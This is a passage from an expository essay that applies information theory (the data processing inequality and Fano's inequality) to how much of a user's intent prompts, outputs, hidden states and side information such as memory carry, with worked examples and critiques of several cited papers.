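Their pain-scale example, in which the patient's report places the severity only within an interval of width 0.1, illustrates this. The ideal treatment intensity follows a normal distribution centred on the true severity, with standard deviation σ. For a model that predicts the midpoint of the interval, the average squared error is 0.1²/12, and dividing by 2σ² turns it into a loss of

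1/(2400σ²) nats.

At σ = 0.1 the loss is about 0.04 nats, or 0.06 bits. It would be 100 times larger at σ = 0.01, so whether it matters depends on how precisely the treatment has to match the severity.

A patient who could write "about 63 out of 100" would narrow the interval to 0.01 and cut the loss by a factor of 100, to about 0.0004 nats at σ = 0.1. The original loss therefore comes from the ten-point scale, and language can easily be more precise. Patients may not be able to judge their pain to the nearest hundredth, but then their own knowledge limits the treatment, and a richer way of communicating wouldn't help much.

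#### Limits on what the model may say

In Theorem 2, Mguni and colleagues prove another minimum loss, which comes from safety rules or other policies that restrict a model's outputs. If the ideal distribution falls outside what the rules permit, the model can't match it, no matter how much the prompt conveys about what the user wants.

In their example, a model estimates the probability that a patient needs urgent care, and a rule caps the estimate. Suppose the right answer is 80% and the cap is 50%. The loss is at least 0.28 bits, and a more detailed prompt doesn't reduce it if the cap stays the same. If the rule is a bad one, the remedy is to change it.

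The paper's final theorem states that the larger of the two minimum losses is positive. Whether this result supports a claim about prompts depends on which loss is positive, because a model can have a positive minimum loss even when H(G|P) is zero.

### Majumdar's reliability ceiling

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, expresses the limit as a ratio. X is the prompt and Y is the target output, meaning the one the user should receive. Y is therefore closer to G than to O, especially if we define intents by the outputs that satisfy them. The reliability ceiling is

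I(X;Y)/H(Y), or in our notation I(G;P)/H(G).

In the summary example it is 2/4, or 0.5. By the data processing inequality, the output can't carry a larger share of the information about the target than the prompt does, whatever the model's size or design.

Majumdar divides the shortfall into two parts. The resolvable gap comes from missing facts that someone could give the model, such as a user's preferences or the relevant code. The subjective gap comes from matters with no settled answer, such as some aesthetic judgements. Suppose the user's saved settings record the tone they want, but nothing could settle whether to include figures. If tone and figures each account for 1 of the 4 bits, adding the settings raises the ceiling from 0.5 to 0.75, and no further context can raise it. Majumdar's Theorem 11 states the general rule that extra context never lowers the ceiling and raises it by the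 information the context adds about the target, divided by H(Y).

The division is useful, but where the line falls depends on whose intent we count. Readers may disagree about whether a poem should rhyme even when the person who asked for it knows. For that person the gap is resolvable, because a single question would close it. A subjective gap requires something more like the undecided user discussed earlier, who has no answer to give. Majumdar classes all creative writing as "unverifiable", which is plausible for a panel of judges but less so for one user with a definite request.

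The ceiling is a share of information, not an accuracy, so a "reliability ceiling of 50%" doesn't mean that half of the answers must be wrong. Prompts that state two choices and ready-made prompts that are sometimes wrong both have a ceiling of 0.5, but the best possible guesser is right 25% of the time with the first and 71% with the second. The ceiling can even be zero while accuracy is high. If nine users in ten want a plain tone and nobody mentions it, the prompt gives no information about the tone, but a model that always writes plainly is right 90% of the time.

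Majumdar also argues that writing one token at a time lowers the limit further, because an early mistake makes later ones more likely. The mechanism is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish the stronger limit. It subtracts a positive loss at each token from the information that the output and the target share once the prompt is known. Under the paper's own Markov property, that information is already zero, so it can't be reduced further.

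#### What the benchmark scores show

As evidence that ceilings differ between tasks, Majumdar compares the best scores on benchmarks for code, mathematics, question answering and writing. A saturation index, exp(−R²), measures whether the leading models have bunched together. R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by an estimate of the gap's standard error, so an index near 1 means that the top five are hard to tell apart.

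Six of the seven writing benchmarks show high saturation, and most have top scores well below the maximum. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation have nearly perfect top scores. Majumdar thinks this suggests that writing tasks depend on context that no model can have.

The index partly builds this pattern in. The standard error is largest for scores near 50%, so the same gap gives a higher index there. On a benchmark with 400 questions and a gap of five percentage points between first and fifth place, scores of 60% and 55% give an index of about 0.90 (very high saturation), while scores of 97% and 92% give about 0.61 (moderate). The calculation also divides by the square root of the number of questions, whereas an ordinary standard error divides by the number itself. With the ordinary formula, the index for 60% and 55% falls to about 0.13, which counts as low.

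Even a real plateau could have other explanations. The leading models may share the same weaknesses because their developers train them in similar ways, or the judges of a writing benchmark may almost never give full marks. A better test would be to add the supposedly missing context and check whether scores rise. Comparing this kind of limit with real models also requires estimates of H(Y) and I(X;Y), and Majumdar doesn't estimate either for any of the benchmarks.

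## What the data processing inequality does and does not guarantee about an output

Fano's inequality gives a minimum error for guessing the user's intent G from the prompt P. The same minimum applies to guessing G from any output O that a model computes from the prompt, because the data processing inequality gives H(G|O) ≥ H(G|P) whenever O depends on G only through P (G → P → O).

O can be a finished answer, an expanded version of the prompt, a long chain of reasoning, a hundred alternative answers or the output of a much larger model. On average, none of these can be more informative about this user's intent than the prompt was.

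Suppose a model expands "Summarise this report" into a page of instructions for a short, formal summary with figures for experts. The page is far more specific than the prompt, but the added details are the model's guesses about users in general. Every user who types those three words is equally likely to get that page, whatever they want, so someone who reads it still lacks all 4 bits.

Resampling can recover information that a single output loses, but no more than the prompt contains. Suppose half of users ask for a lay summary and half for an expert one, and the model writes for the wrong reader one time in four. One summary then gives about 0.19 bits about which reader the user wanted. Three summaries from the same prompt give about 0.45 bits, and with enough of them the total approaches 1 bit, which is all the prompt contains about the reader. If the user never mentioned tone, no number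 of samples will reveal the tone they wanted, because even a hundred formal summaries would only show that the model tends to write formally.

A larger model may follow instructions more reliably and so come closer to the limit, but it can't raise it.

### When an output loses nothing

The output keeps everything the prompt gives about the intent when I(G;P|O) = 0. Combined with the Markov property, this gives a condition that is easier to check:

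Pr(g|p) = Pr(g|o) for every intent g, output o and prompt p that could have produced o.

An output preserves all of a prompt's information about intent only if every prompt that can lead to that output leaves the same probabilities over intents. For example, "for a lay reader" and "for a non-specialist" can lead to the same summary without loss, because people who write either phrase tend to want the same things.

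Defaults often break the condition. Suppose half of users state whether they want a lay or an expert summary, and the other half don't say. In each group, half want a lay summary and half want an expert one. The model follows instructions and writes for lay readers when it has none. A lay summary can then come from a prompt that asked for one or from a prompt that didn't specify. The probability that the user wants a lay summary is 1 given the first prompt and 0.5 given the second. The prompt provides 0.5 bits of information about which summary the user wants, while the output provides only about 0.31.

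The model could avoid this loss by adding a note such as "You didn't say who this is for, so I have assumed a lay reader." The note separates the user's choices from the model's defaults, though it doesn't reveal what the user wanted. The output would then be a sufficient statistic for the user's intended reader.

### Hidden states and output text

Inside the model, the equality holds almost automatically. Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and update it through many layers. The final hidden state of the last token determines the probabilities of the next one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from prompts to last-token states is injective with probability one, meaning that different prompts produce different states. This holds even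 though some components of a transformer send different inputs to the same value.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, because the usual components of a transformer are real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution hits with probability zero. One parameter setting that separates the two prompts rules out the possibility that the function is zero everywhere, and Nikolaou and colleagues show how to construct one for any pair. The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs, and a randomly initialised model separates all of them with probability one.

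Gradient descent, the standard training method, almost surely doesn't move the parameters into the exceptional set in any finite number of steps. Each step is also a real-analytic map. It can stretch and bend the parameter space but can't squash a region with positive volume into a set of measure zero. The parameters therefore still have a continuous distribution after training, and the argument for the initial model applies again.

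If only one prompt could have produced a given hidden state, the equality condition holds for any definition of the intent:

H(G|hidden state) = H(G|P).

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in existing models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that matched in any model or layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. They again found no matches, including among the more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B.

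Their algorithm SIPIT recovers a prompt from hidden states one token at a time. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the observed state, then does the same for the next. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. The algorithm needs the states at every position. The last state alone determines the prompt in principle, but they leave recovering it efficiently to future work.

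The theorem treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. A state made of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible 4,000-token prompts than that, so some of them must share a state. But nearly all of those prompts are gibberish. At 3.7 bits per token, Zhong and colleagues' estimate for Reddit stories, 4,000 tokens of ordinary text carry only about 15,000 bits, so there are more than enough possible states for real prompts to have separate ones. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly describes typical language models as not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, but invertible if the inputs are restricted.

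Nikolaou and colleagues call the hidden states lossless because they preserve all the information in the prompt, but they can't restore information about the user's intent that the prompt left out. If a prompt leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the intent, a perfect copy of that prompt inside the model leaves the same 2 bits.

Output text usually preserves much less of the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues note that methods that infer prompts from generated text give only approximate reconstructions. A reply of "Yes", for example, could follow millions of different questions. But an output can lose much of the prompt and still keep everything about the intent, as with the two phrases for a lay reader.

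### A better prompt doesn't guarantee a better output

The inequality sets a lower bound on H(G|O), but the actual value can be much higher. Suppose one model receives the prompt that states only length and reader, follows it, and picks the tone and the use of figures at random. Another model receives a prompt that states all four choices but follows only the length, and always writes formally for experts, with figures.

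| Prompt | H(G\|P) | H(G\|O) | Summary matches all four wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| States two choices, model follows both | 2 bits | 2 bits | 25% |
| States four choices, model follows one | 0 bits | 3 bits | 12.5% |

The inequality holds in both rows, yet the prompt with more information leads to the less informative output. The full prompt makes a perfect match possible, but experiments are needed to show whether a particular model achieves it. A claim that more detailed prompts produce better outputs therefore needs evidence about the model as well as the inequality.

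We can also use the inequality in the other direction, because H(G|P) can't exceed H(G|O). Suppose people who see only the summaries identify the right one of the 16 intents 95% of the time. By Fano's inequality, the summaries leave at most about 0.48 bits of uncertainty, so the prompts can't have left more than that. If people failed to identify the intent, we could conclude much less about the prompts, because the model might have left out information they contained.

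### Facts can reach the output without passing through the prompt

"What is the capital of Mongolia?" doesn't contain the answer. A model can still reply "Ulaanbaatar", and someone who thought four cities equally likely has learned 2 bits about Mongolia. This doesn't violate the inequality, which limits information about a variable only if that variable affects the output through the prompt alone. The capital of Mongolia also affects the output through the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because the training text described the world. If W is the capital, the correct chain is

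W → (P, weights) → O,

and the limit is the information in the prompt and the weights together.

The weights don't raise the limit on I(G;O) in the same way, because they were fixed before the user typed anything and would have been the same if the user had wanted something else. They contain a lot of information about what people usually want, but the best possible guesser's probabilities already include it.

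The data processing inequality always concerns information about a particular variable, and the same output can be uninformative about one variable and very informative about another. A reader who hasn't seen the question learns from the answer "Ulaanbaatar" which city is involved, but not whether the user asked for Mongolia's capital or its largest city. A short prompt can therefore produce a long and informative answer, although Chodrow's statement that data processing can't "create information out of thin air" might suggest otherwise when read on its own.

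The question "What is 4,871 × 3,907?" completely determines its answer, so the reply "19,030,997" adds no information in Shannon's sense. The reply is still useful to someone who can't do the multiplication in their head. Entropy ignores the computation needed to get the answer, which the idea of usable information takes into account.

### A single output can be closer to the truth than its prompt

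All the quantities in the inequality are averages over requests. Suppose half of users want a lay summary and half want an expert one, but one in ten types the wrong word. The model writes for the stated reader 80% of the time and for the other reader 20% of the time, regardless of what the user wanted.

In an individual case, the output can be a better guide to the user's intent than the prompt. Suppose a user wanted a lay summary, typed "expert" and got a lay summary anyway. Someone who sees only the prompt gives the true intent a probability of 10%, while someone who sees only the summary gives it 74%. The 74% is the probability that the user and the model both get it right (0.9 × 0.8) plus the probability that their errors cancel (0.1 × 0.2).

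Such cases make up 2% of requests. In another 18%, the user typed the right word but the model wrote for the wrong reader, so the output indicates the intended reader less accurately than the prompt does. On average, the prompt leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the intended reader, and the output leaves about 0.83.

There is also no way to pick out the 2%. Someone who sees both "expert" in the prompt and a lay summary should still give the lay intent a probability of only 10%, because under the Markov property the output adds no information about intent once the prompt is known, even when it happens to match what the user wanted.

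An output can reflect the user's intent better than the literal instruction does if the rest of the prompt shows that the instruction is mistaken. For example, if a user asks for a lay summary "so that our statisticians can check the method", a good model might write for experts. The output still doesn't reflect the intent better than the whole prompt does, because the best possible guesser of the intent would also notice the mention of statisticians. A hurried human reader might miss it, and could learn more from the output than from the prompt.

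### Informative outputs and useful ones

An output can satisfy users without revealing what they wanted. Suppose a model always writes a plain summary followed by a technical appendix. If lay readers are happy to skip the appendix and experts are happy to have it, the output suits both, but it gives 0 bits about which kind of reader the user had in mind. In rate–distortion terms, R(0) is zero for the choice of reader, so the prompt doesn't need to include any information about it.

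At the other extreme, a model that repeats the user's prompt keeps all the information the prompt carries about the intent. I(G;O) then equals I(G;P), the highest value the inequality allows, but a user who asked for a summary still doesn't have one.

This is why the inequality alone can't show that users will be dissatisfied. That conclusion also requires that no single output would suit people with different intents, which Mguni and colleagues assume without giving a reason. The assumption is plausible for some requests, such as a choice between two incompatible file formats, but for many others a slightly longer answer covers both possibilities.

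### The case for reading the prompt instead

A common complaint about generated text is that readers would rather see the prompt. In *I'd rather read the prompt*, Ramsey (2025) argues that the point of creative work is "to share one's own experience" and that what isn't worth writing isn't worth reading. Ramsey wrote the essay in response to grading student assignments, and describes answers that students had evidently copied from a language model as verbose, vague and "constantly repeating the prompt".

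Let G now be what the writer wanted to convey. If the writer publishes the output unedited, and the model had no other information about G, the data processing inequality implies that the published text can't contain more information about G than the prompt does. The text is often much longer, though. If a model turns 50 words into 800, a reader has to read 16 times as much text for at most the same information about G.

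In *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text*, a policy on AI writing for engineers at the company Clay, Alpert (2026) similarly advises anyone about to produce a longer text from a shorter prompt to consider sharing the prompt. Alpert also points out that most documents have one writer and many readers, so the time a writer saves by not editing can be far less than the extra time the team spends reading.

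The policy's title is a stronger claim than the inequality supports. Under the inequality, a rewrite cannot carry more information about the writer's intent than the original did, but it can carry just as much. Whether a rewrite loses anything depends on how finely we define the intent. Replacing "lay reader" with "non-specialist" loses nothing about the kind of summary someone wants. If the writer's exact emphasis and choice of words count as part of the intent, almost any rewrite will lose something. Alpert does count them, which is reasonable for a document meant to show how an engineer thinks about a problem.

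Alpert attributes the loss to rewriting by someone or something without the most detailed picture of what the writer meant. The inequality likewise applies to a rewriter working from the draft alone, whereas a writer revising their own draft can add information about the intent because they still know what they meant.

#### What the reader takes the text to mean

Generated text can also mislead readers who don't know where it came from. In the earlier example, where the model writes for lay readers by default, a reader who knows how the model behaves gives a lay summary a two-thirds chance of matching what the user wanted. A reader who thinks a person wrote the summary might assume that the person chose lay readers deliberately, and would then be far too confident that it matches. Readers can make the same mistake about an argument, an example or a confident tone that the model supplied.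 Alpert therefore requires writers to stand behind every sentence, but allows them to quote generated text if they clearly mark it.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) makes a stronger case, arguing that readers care about the thinking behind a text as well as the text itself, and that two people can reach identical words by different routes. When someone makes a claim, readers want to know how that person came to believe it, to ask follow-up questions, and to keep track of how often the person is right. The discussion forum LessWrong says the essay substantially informed the thinking behind its 2026 policy on generated text.

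In terms of conditional independence, the claim is that the writer's thoughts still matter once the text is known. If an engineer publishes a warning that a bridge is unsafe, readers want to know whether the engineer inspected it. A generated warning may describe typical signs of damage in convincing detail without being evidence that anyone looked. Seeing the prompt "Write a warning that this bridge is unsafe" would make that clearer, but readers still wouldn't know whether anyone had inspected the bridge. TsviBT asks writers for the prompt, but much of what TsviBT values, such as the ability to question the writer, isn't in the prompt.

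The same is true of some of Ramsey's students. If a student pasted in only the assignment question, the instructor already knows the prompt. Reading it would save time and show that the student had added nothing, but it wouldn't reveal what the student thought about the subject.

#### Readers who want something else

A reader who wants facts can get more from the output than from the prompt. *just posting some prompts* publishes the instructions for a series of generated research reports. One asks for a comparison of criminal procedure in 11 Western countries, covering matters such as bail, access to counsel and double jeopardy. The resulting report has a table for each element and cites case law throughout. Someone who wants to know how bail works in Denmark can find an answer in the report, though it may contain errors, but not in the prompt.

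Another prompt in the post is for a paper arguing that the competition in prisoner's dilemmas is often good for society, and it includes the opposing view and price competition as an example. The prompt is probably enough for a reader who mainly wants to know the writer's position, but judging whether that position is right would require the evidence in the paper.

However, most of the published instructions aren't the original prompts. The writer could recover only a few of the originals, and the other instructions are specifications that the model Claude produced from the lost prompts. Because such a specification is already an output, it may contain ideas that came from the model, and it can't contain more information about the writer's intent than the lost prompt did.

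The post also quotes Byrne Hobart, who wants people to share prompts so that ChatGPT can write the essay "in the context of my interests". This could work well for a reader with an equally capable model, since the new essay would draw on similar knowledge and could leave out what the reader already knows. But it takes time, the result may differ from the original, and the reader would have to repeat any checking the first writer did. The reader would also need any private notes or files that came with the original prompt.

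Other readers want an explanation or a finished product, such as an account of how a vaccine works or a recipe app that runs. Ramsey also criticises programs that people generate from prompts without much attention to the code, and mentions a recipe app that leaked its OpenAI keys. The leak is a good reason to distrust the app, but it is unrelated to how much of the developer's intent the app conveys. Users of a secure app wouldn't care if it revealed very little about what its developer had in mind.

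#### When the text reveals more than the prompt

A published output can convey more about the user's intent than the prompt does. Suppose a user specifies the length and audience of a summary, gets four versions that cover every combination of tone and figures, and publishes the one that matches their intent. The prompt gives 2 bits about the intent, but the published summary reflects all four choices and can give 4.

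The data processing inequality applies to the four drafts as a set, but not to the published summary, because the user's selection depends directly on the intent. Choosing one of n drafts can add at most log₂ n bits, which is 2 bits here. Editing can add much more, since a single rewritten sentence can carry dozens of bits. TsviBT accepts that the objection gets weaker as a writer changes more of the generated text.

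Publishing the prompt with the text would serve most of these readers. Unedited text adds no information about the writer's intent for someone who has the prompt, but it still contains the facts and the explanation. Text that the writer chose or edited also shows what they decided after sending the prompt.

### Measuring the human contribution

The question of how much of a generated text is the writer's own also comes up when people have to decide who deserves credit for it. One way to measure this is the share of the output's information that the prompt accounts for:

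human contribution = I(P;O)/H(O) = 1 − H(O|P)/H(O).

For a single text o and prompt p, the corresponding measure compares how improbable the text is with and without the prompt. If specifying the text takes 2,000 bits without the prompt and 1,500 bits with it, the prompt accounts for 25% of the bits. Both probabilities have to be estimated, usually with a language model, and the probability without the prompt also depends on what other people ask for.

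The measure shows how far the prompt determined the text, which is different from how much the person put into it. Suppose the model follows the prompt that states the length and the reader, and chooses the tone and the use of figures at random. If we describe a summary by those four features alone, H(O) is 4 bits and the user's share is 50%. If the model also picks one of 1,000 equally likely wordings, H(O) rises to about 14 bits and the share falls to about 14%. If the model instead always returns the same text for the same prompt, H(O|P) is zero and the share is 100%, even though the user typed the same words in all three cases.

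A three-word prompt can therefore score 100% for a long essay, as long as the model isn't random. Almost all of the essay's content then comes from the weights, but the weights are the same for every user, so they don't contribute to H(O). The score covers only the variation between texts, so it can't show how much the prompt or the weights contributed to what the texts have in common.

It also counts anything in the prompt that affects the output, whether or not the user cared about it. If a user tosses a coin to decide between typing "formal" and "plain", the coin toss counts as a human contribution. To measure how much of the intent reaches the text, we would use I(G;O) instead. The Markov property is symmetric, so the chain also runs backwards, O → P → G, and the data processing inequality then gives

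I(G;O) ≤ I(P;O).

If the prompt is the user's only influence on the text, the contribution measure is thus an upper limit on the share of the output's information that reflects the intent. If the user also chooses among drafts, the measure can be too low. In the example with four summaries, the prompt accounts for 2 of the 4 bits in the published version, so the user's measured share is 50%, even though the user decided all four features.

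## Checking that the output depends on the intent only through the prompt

Every limit so far relies on the Markov property, which means that two users who send the same prompt get the same probability distribution over outputs, even if they want different things. This is easy to guarantee for a model used on its own, but it is often false for a product built around one.

### When the property holds by construction

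Suppose the output depends only on the prompt, the model's weights and the random numbers that pick each word. Then O = f(P, R), where the weights determine the function f and R stands for the random numbers. If R is independent of the intent and the prompt, then

Pr(o|g, p) = Pr(f(p, R) = o) = Pr(o|p),

which is the Markov property. The argument needs the weights to stay the same whoever is asking, the random numbers to have nothing to do with the user, and P to include everything the model reads.

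A direct API call to a model can meet all of these conditions. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the API is stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation with each request. Anthropic is also testing message threads, which store the conversation on the server so that later requests contain only the new messages. With threads, two identical requests can continue different conversations and get different replies.

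An application can break the property even if it uses a stateless interface. If it adds the user's job title to each request, the text the user typed is no longer the whole input. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps start every conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer. If all users get the same instructions, we can treat them as part of f, and the property still holds.

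What looks like randomness in the output can also depend on other requests. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the numerical results for one request may depend on which others share the batch. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines another cause, in which the server reuses stored computation from an earlier request that began the same way. These effects break the property only if the other requests are related to what this user wants, as they might be when a whole class works on one assignment at the same time. Even then, the effects probably carry negligible information about anyone's intent.

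### What else reaches the model

Consumer products are designed to use more than the prompt. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT may also use the name on the account. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, someone who once mentioned liking Thai food later asks "What should I have for lunch?", and ChatGPT may take that preference into account in its answer.

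Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. A user who mentions in one chat that a deadline has moved doesn't need to repeat it in the next. On paid plans, Claude can also search the user's past chats.

Location and time often reach the model without any saved history. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a user asks for good restaurants "near me", and ChatGPT may infer from the IP address that the user is in the San Francisco area and search for "top restaurants San Francisco". If it remembers that the user is vegan, it may add that to the search. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* lists the time zone, country, device type and language among the data sent with a ChatGPT request. DuckDuckGo sends model providers the date, time zone and preferred units. The date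 matters for a question like "Who won last night?", which refers to a different match every day.

Attached files can also indicate what the user wants. The report in the summary example was the same in every case, so it gave no information about which summary the user wanted. If users attach different reports, a report full of regression tables makes it more likely that the user wants a summary for experts.

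Some tools read the user's accounts. Google lets subscribers connect Gemini to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, their search history and YouTube. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives an anecdote in which a customer at a counter needs a licence plate number and Gemini finds it in a photo.

Whether the photo gives the model any information about the intent depends on how we define G. If the intent is "tell me my plate number", the prompt already conveys it and the photo only supplies a fact. If we define intents by the outputs that satisfy them, users with different plates have different intents, and the photo supplies almost all of the information about the intent, or about 23 bits if the plate number is seven random digits.

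A search of public web pages is more like the weights. It gives the model facts but doesn't help it distinguish between two users who send the same prompt, unless the query or the results depend on who is asking.

### A bound that includes side information

Let S be all the side information the model receives. If the output depends on the intent only through the prompt and S together, then (P, S) can take the place of P in the data processing inequality:

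I(G;O) ≤ I(G;P,S).

The chain rule splits the right-hand side into what the prompt gives and what S adds for someone who already has the prompt:

I(G;O) ≤ I(G;P) + I(G;S|P).

In terms of remaining uncertainty, this is H(G|O) ≥ H(G|P) − I(G;S|P).

Suppose the prompt states the length and the reader, which gives 2 bits, and a saved memory records the user's preferred tone. If the memory is always right, it adds 1 bit and the limit rises to 3 bits. If it is right nine times in ten, it adds about 0.53 bits. A time zone unrelated to the user's choices adds nothing.

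The last case shows that side information doesn't necessarily break the Markov property. For a fixed prompt, the output depends on the intent only through S, so the data processing inequality applies again:

I(G;O|P) ≤ I(G;S|P).

If S adds no information about the intent once the prompt is known, the right-hand side is zero. The output then adds none either, which is the original Markov property.

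Cheng and Cotterell use the same split for human conversation. In our notation,

H(G|P) = H(G|P,S) + I(G;S|P).

Cheng and Cotterell give the example of two people who have just had dinner. One asks in Mandarin whether the other has chewing gum, leaving out the word for "you". The listener can't tell from the sentence alone whose gum the speaker means, but can tell from the situation. Their assumption that shared context leaves little uncertainty is less safe for a model, which may have only a few saved facts about the user's situation.

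Mguni and colleagues prove a minimum loss that also allows for side information. The part of their system that rewrites the prompt may also receive memory, earlier interactions or metadata. Their limit B applies to the rewritten prompt, so it must include anything these sources contribute. A vague prompt therefore isn't enough to show that B is small.

### "Same as last time"

Side information can matter even when it seems to reveal nothing about the intent. Suppose a user wants a document in format A or format B. The two are equally likely, and so are the two possible formats of the previous document, which has no influence on the choice. The user never names the format:

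| Last time | User wants | User writes |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | "same as last time" |
| A | B | "the other one" |
| B | A | "the other one" |
| B | B | "same as last time" |

Someone who reads only "same as last time" can't tell which format the user wants, because the previous one could have been either. The prompt therefore gives 0 bits. Someone who sees only that the last document was in format A also learns nothing, since the user is equally likely to want A or B this time. But with both the prompt and the record, the format is certain:

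I(G;P) = 0, I(G;S) = 0, I(G;S|P) = 1 bit.

A model with access to the record can choose the right format every time, so I(G;O) is 1 bit even though I(G;P) is zero. The inequality for the prompt alone fails by 1 bit, while the bound with side information holds with equality.

The quantity to check is I(G;S|P), the information the record adds once the prompt is known. A developer who checked only whether past formats predict current ones would find no relationship and might conclude that the record was harmless.

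The same check can mislead when the record and the intent are related. If users want the same format as last time in 80% of cases, the record alone provides about 0.28 bits of information about the format, but it adds a full bit to the prompt. The check can also overstate what stored information adds. If a saved memory correctly records that someone prefers a plain tone, and this person also states the tone in every prompt, the memory is informative by itself but adds nothing to the prompt.

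### Why the weights usually don't break the chain

The weights are fixed before the request and shared by all users, so the information they contain about what people usually want doesn't raise the limit on I(G;O). They can seem to supply extra information when the analyst has less information about users than the weights contain. Suppose an analyst knows that either 90% or 10% of users prefer a plain tone, and considers both equally likely. For the analyst, the tone a user wants has 1 bit of entropy. A model trained on many requests has in effect learned which percentage is right, which leaves only about 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits are information about the population, which should already be in the probabilities we use to calculate H(G).

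Mguni and colleagues assume that training tasks and users' tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under this assumption, someone who knows the distribution learns nothing more about a new user's task from the training examples.

If a developer tunes a separate copy of the model on each customer's own data, two customers who send the same prompt are using different weights, and the difference may reflect what they want. In that case the weights belong in S.

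For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on. The resulting weights are the same for everyone, so this training can't tailor the output to different users who send identical prompts. It can help with a prompt that only one person would write. Suppose someone discusses a product code-named Heron in many chats, and a later model learns what Heron is. When the same person asks for "a tagline for Heron", the model can use what it learned from those chats.

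Whether this person's chats in the training data count as side information depends on the probabilities we start from. If those probabilities already include what people who mention Heron tend to mean, the prompt conveys it. If we set them without using this person's history, the training data added information and we should count it in S. One person's chats are a tiny part of the training data, so this probably matters much less than saved memory.

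### What the wording gives away

P is the exact text of the prompt, including its typing errors, dialect and choice of words. If a model infers from a user's spelling that they would prefer a simple explanation, that information came through the prompt, so the Markov property still holds whether or not the user meant to reveal it.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested how models respond to such cues. They added the same questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between people and language models. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries, and the right answer was not supposed to depend on the user's identity. For some of these subjects, Llama 3 and Qwen3 answered more than half the questions differently for Black and White users, or for women and men.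 On medical questions, for example, the models were more likely to advise Black users than White users to seek help.

These results are consistent with the chain if P is the whole input, because the models also received the earlier conversation, which differed between people. They look like a violation if P is only the final question, since the same question led to different outputs for different people.

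The experiment doesn't separate dialect from other cues. People from different groups may have talked about different subjects, and the conversations included the earlier models' replies. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) isolates dialect better by changing only a few features of a prompt, such as adding "lah" for Singapore English, while keeping its keywords and intent. The edited prompts may sound less natural than real speech. Neither design tests the Markov property, because both change the input.

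#### Inferring personal attributes

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) measures how much people reveal without stating it. Zaman and Garimella collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages that explicitly described the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Llama-3.3-70B then guessed each user's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of guesses that are right with the share of each group's members that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

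| Attribute | Llama-3.3-70B | Simpler trained classifier | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The detailed results imply that the model named the right country for about 81% of users. The user's country has about 1.9 bits of entropy in this sample, and by Fano's inequality at most about 1.1 bits remain once the message histories are known. The histories therefore give at least about 0.8 bits about the country. Some of this information is expected, since messages in Portuguese make Brazil very likely.

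Many of the model's errors came from stereotypes. It took technical questions as a sign that the user was male or Western, classified almost half of the women as men, and didn't identify any of the users aged 45 or over. A better guesser might have found information about age or gender that this model missed, so these errors don't show that the messages contained none. The results also come from whole histories, and a single prompt usually reveals less.

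The information can also persist inside a model. Some models keep a recurrent state, a running set of numbers that summarises the text so far. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a program given only 0.174% of this state estimated the author's age to within five years for 47.7% of 300 authors. Always guessing the median age was that accurate for 24.0%. The authors were synthetic, so real people's ages may be harder to estimate.

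*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that language models can even match pseudonymous accounts to real people using unstructured posts. If a prompt identifies its author, the best guesser should use that person's probabilities over intents. But none of these studies measured intent. Knowing someone's country or age helps the guesser only to the extent that people from different countries or age groups want different things.

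### Testing a real system

To test whether a product breaks the Markov property, we keep the full visible input fixed, change something that should matter only through hidden side information, and compare the outputs. For the summary example, a test could work like this:

1. Write down everything that counts as P, including attached files and any earlier turns.
2. Set up two accounts that differ only in their history. In one, the user has repeatedly asked for formal summaries, and in the other for plain ones.
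3. Send "Summarise this report" many times from each account, starting a new chat each time and switching between accounts in random order.
4. Ask a person or a program to guess from each output which account it came from.
5. Repeat the test with two accounts that have the same history.

A single pair of different outputs doesn't show that the account affects the output, because the model samples at random. Even with sampling turned off, outputs can differ because of batching or stored computation. With 200 outputs from each account, a guesser with no information will usually be right between 45% and 55% of the time. If the guesser is right 75% of the time, Fano's inequality implies that each output carries, on average, at least 0.19 bits about which account produced it.

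If the two accounts with the same history also produce distinguishable outputs, something other than the history is responsible.

#### Choosing what to vary

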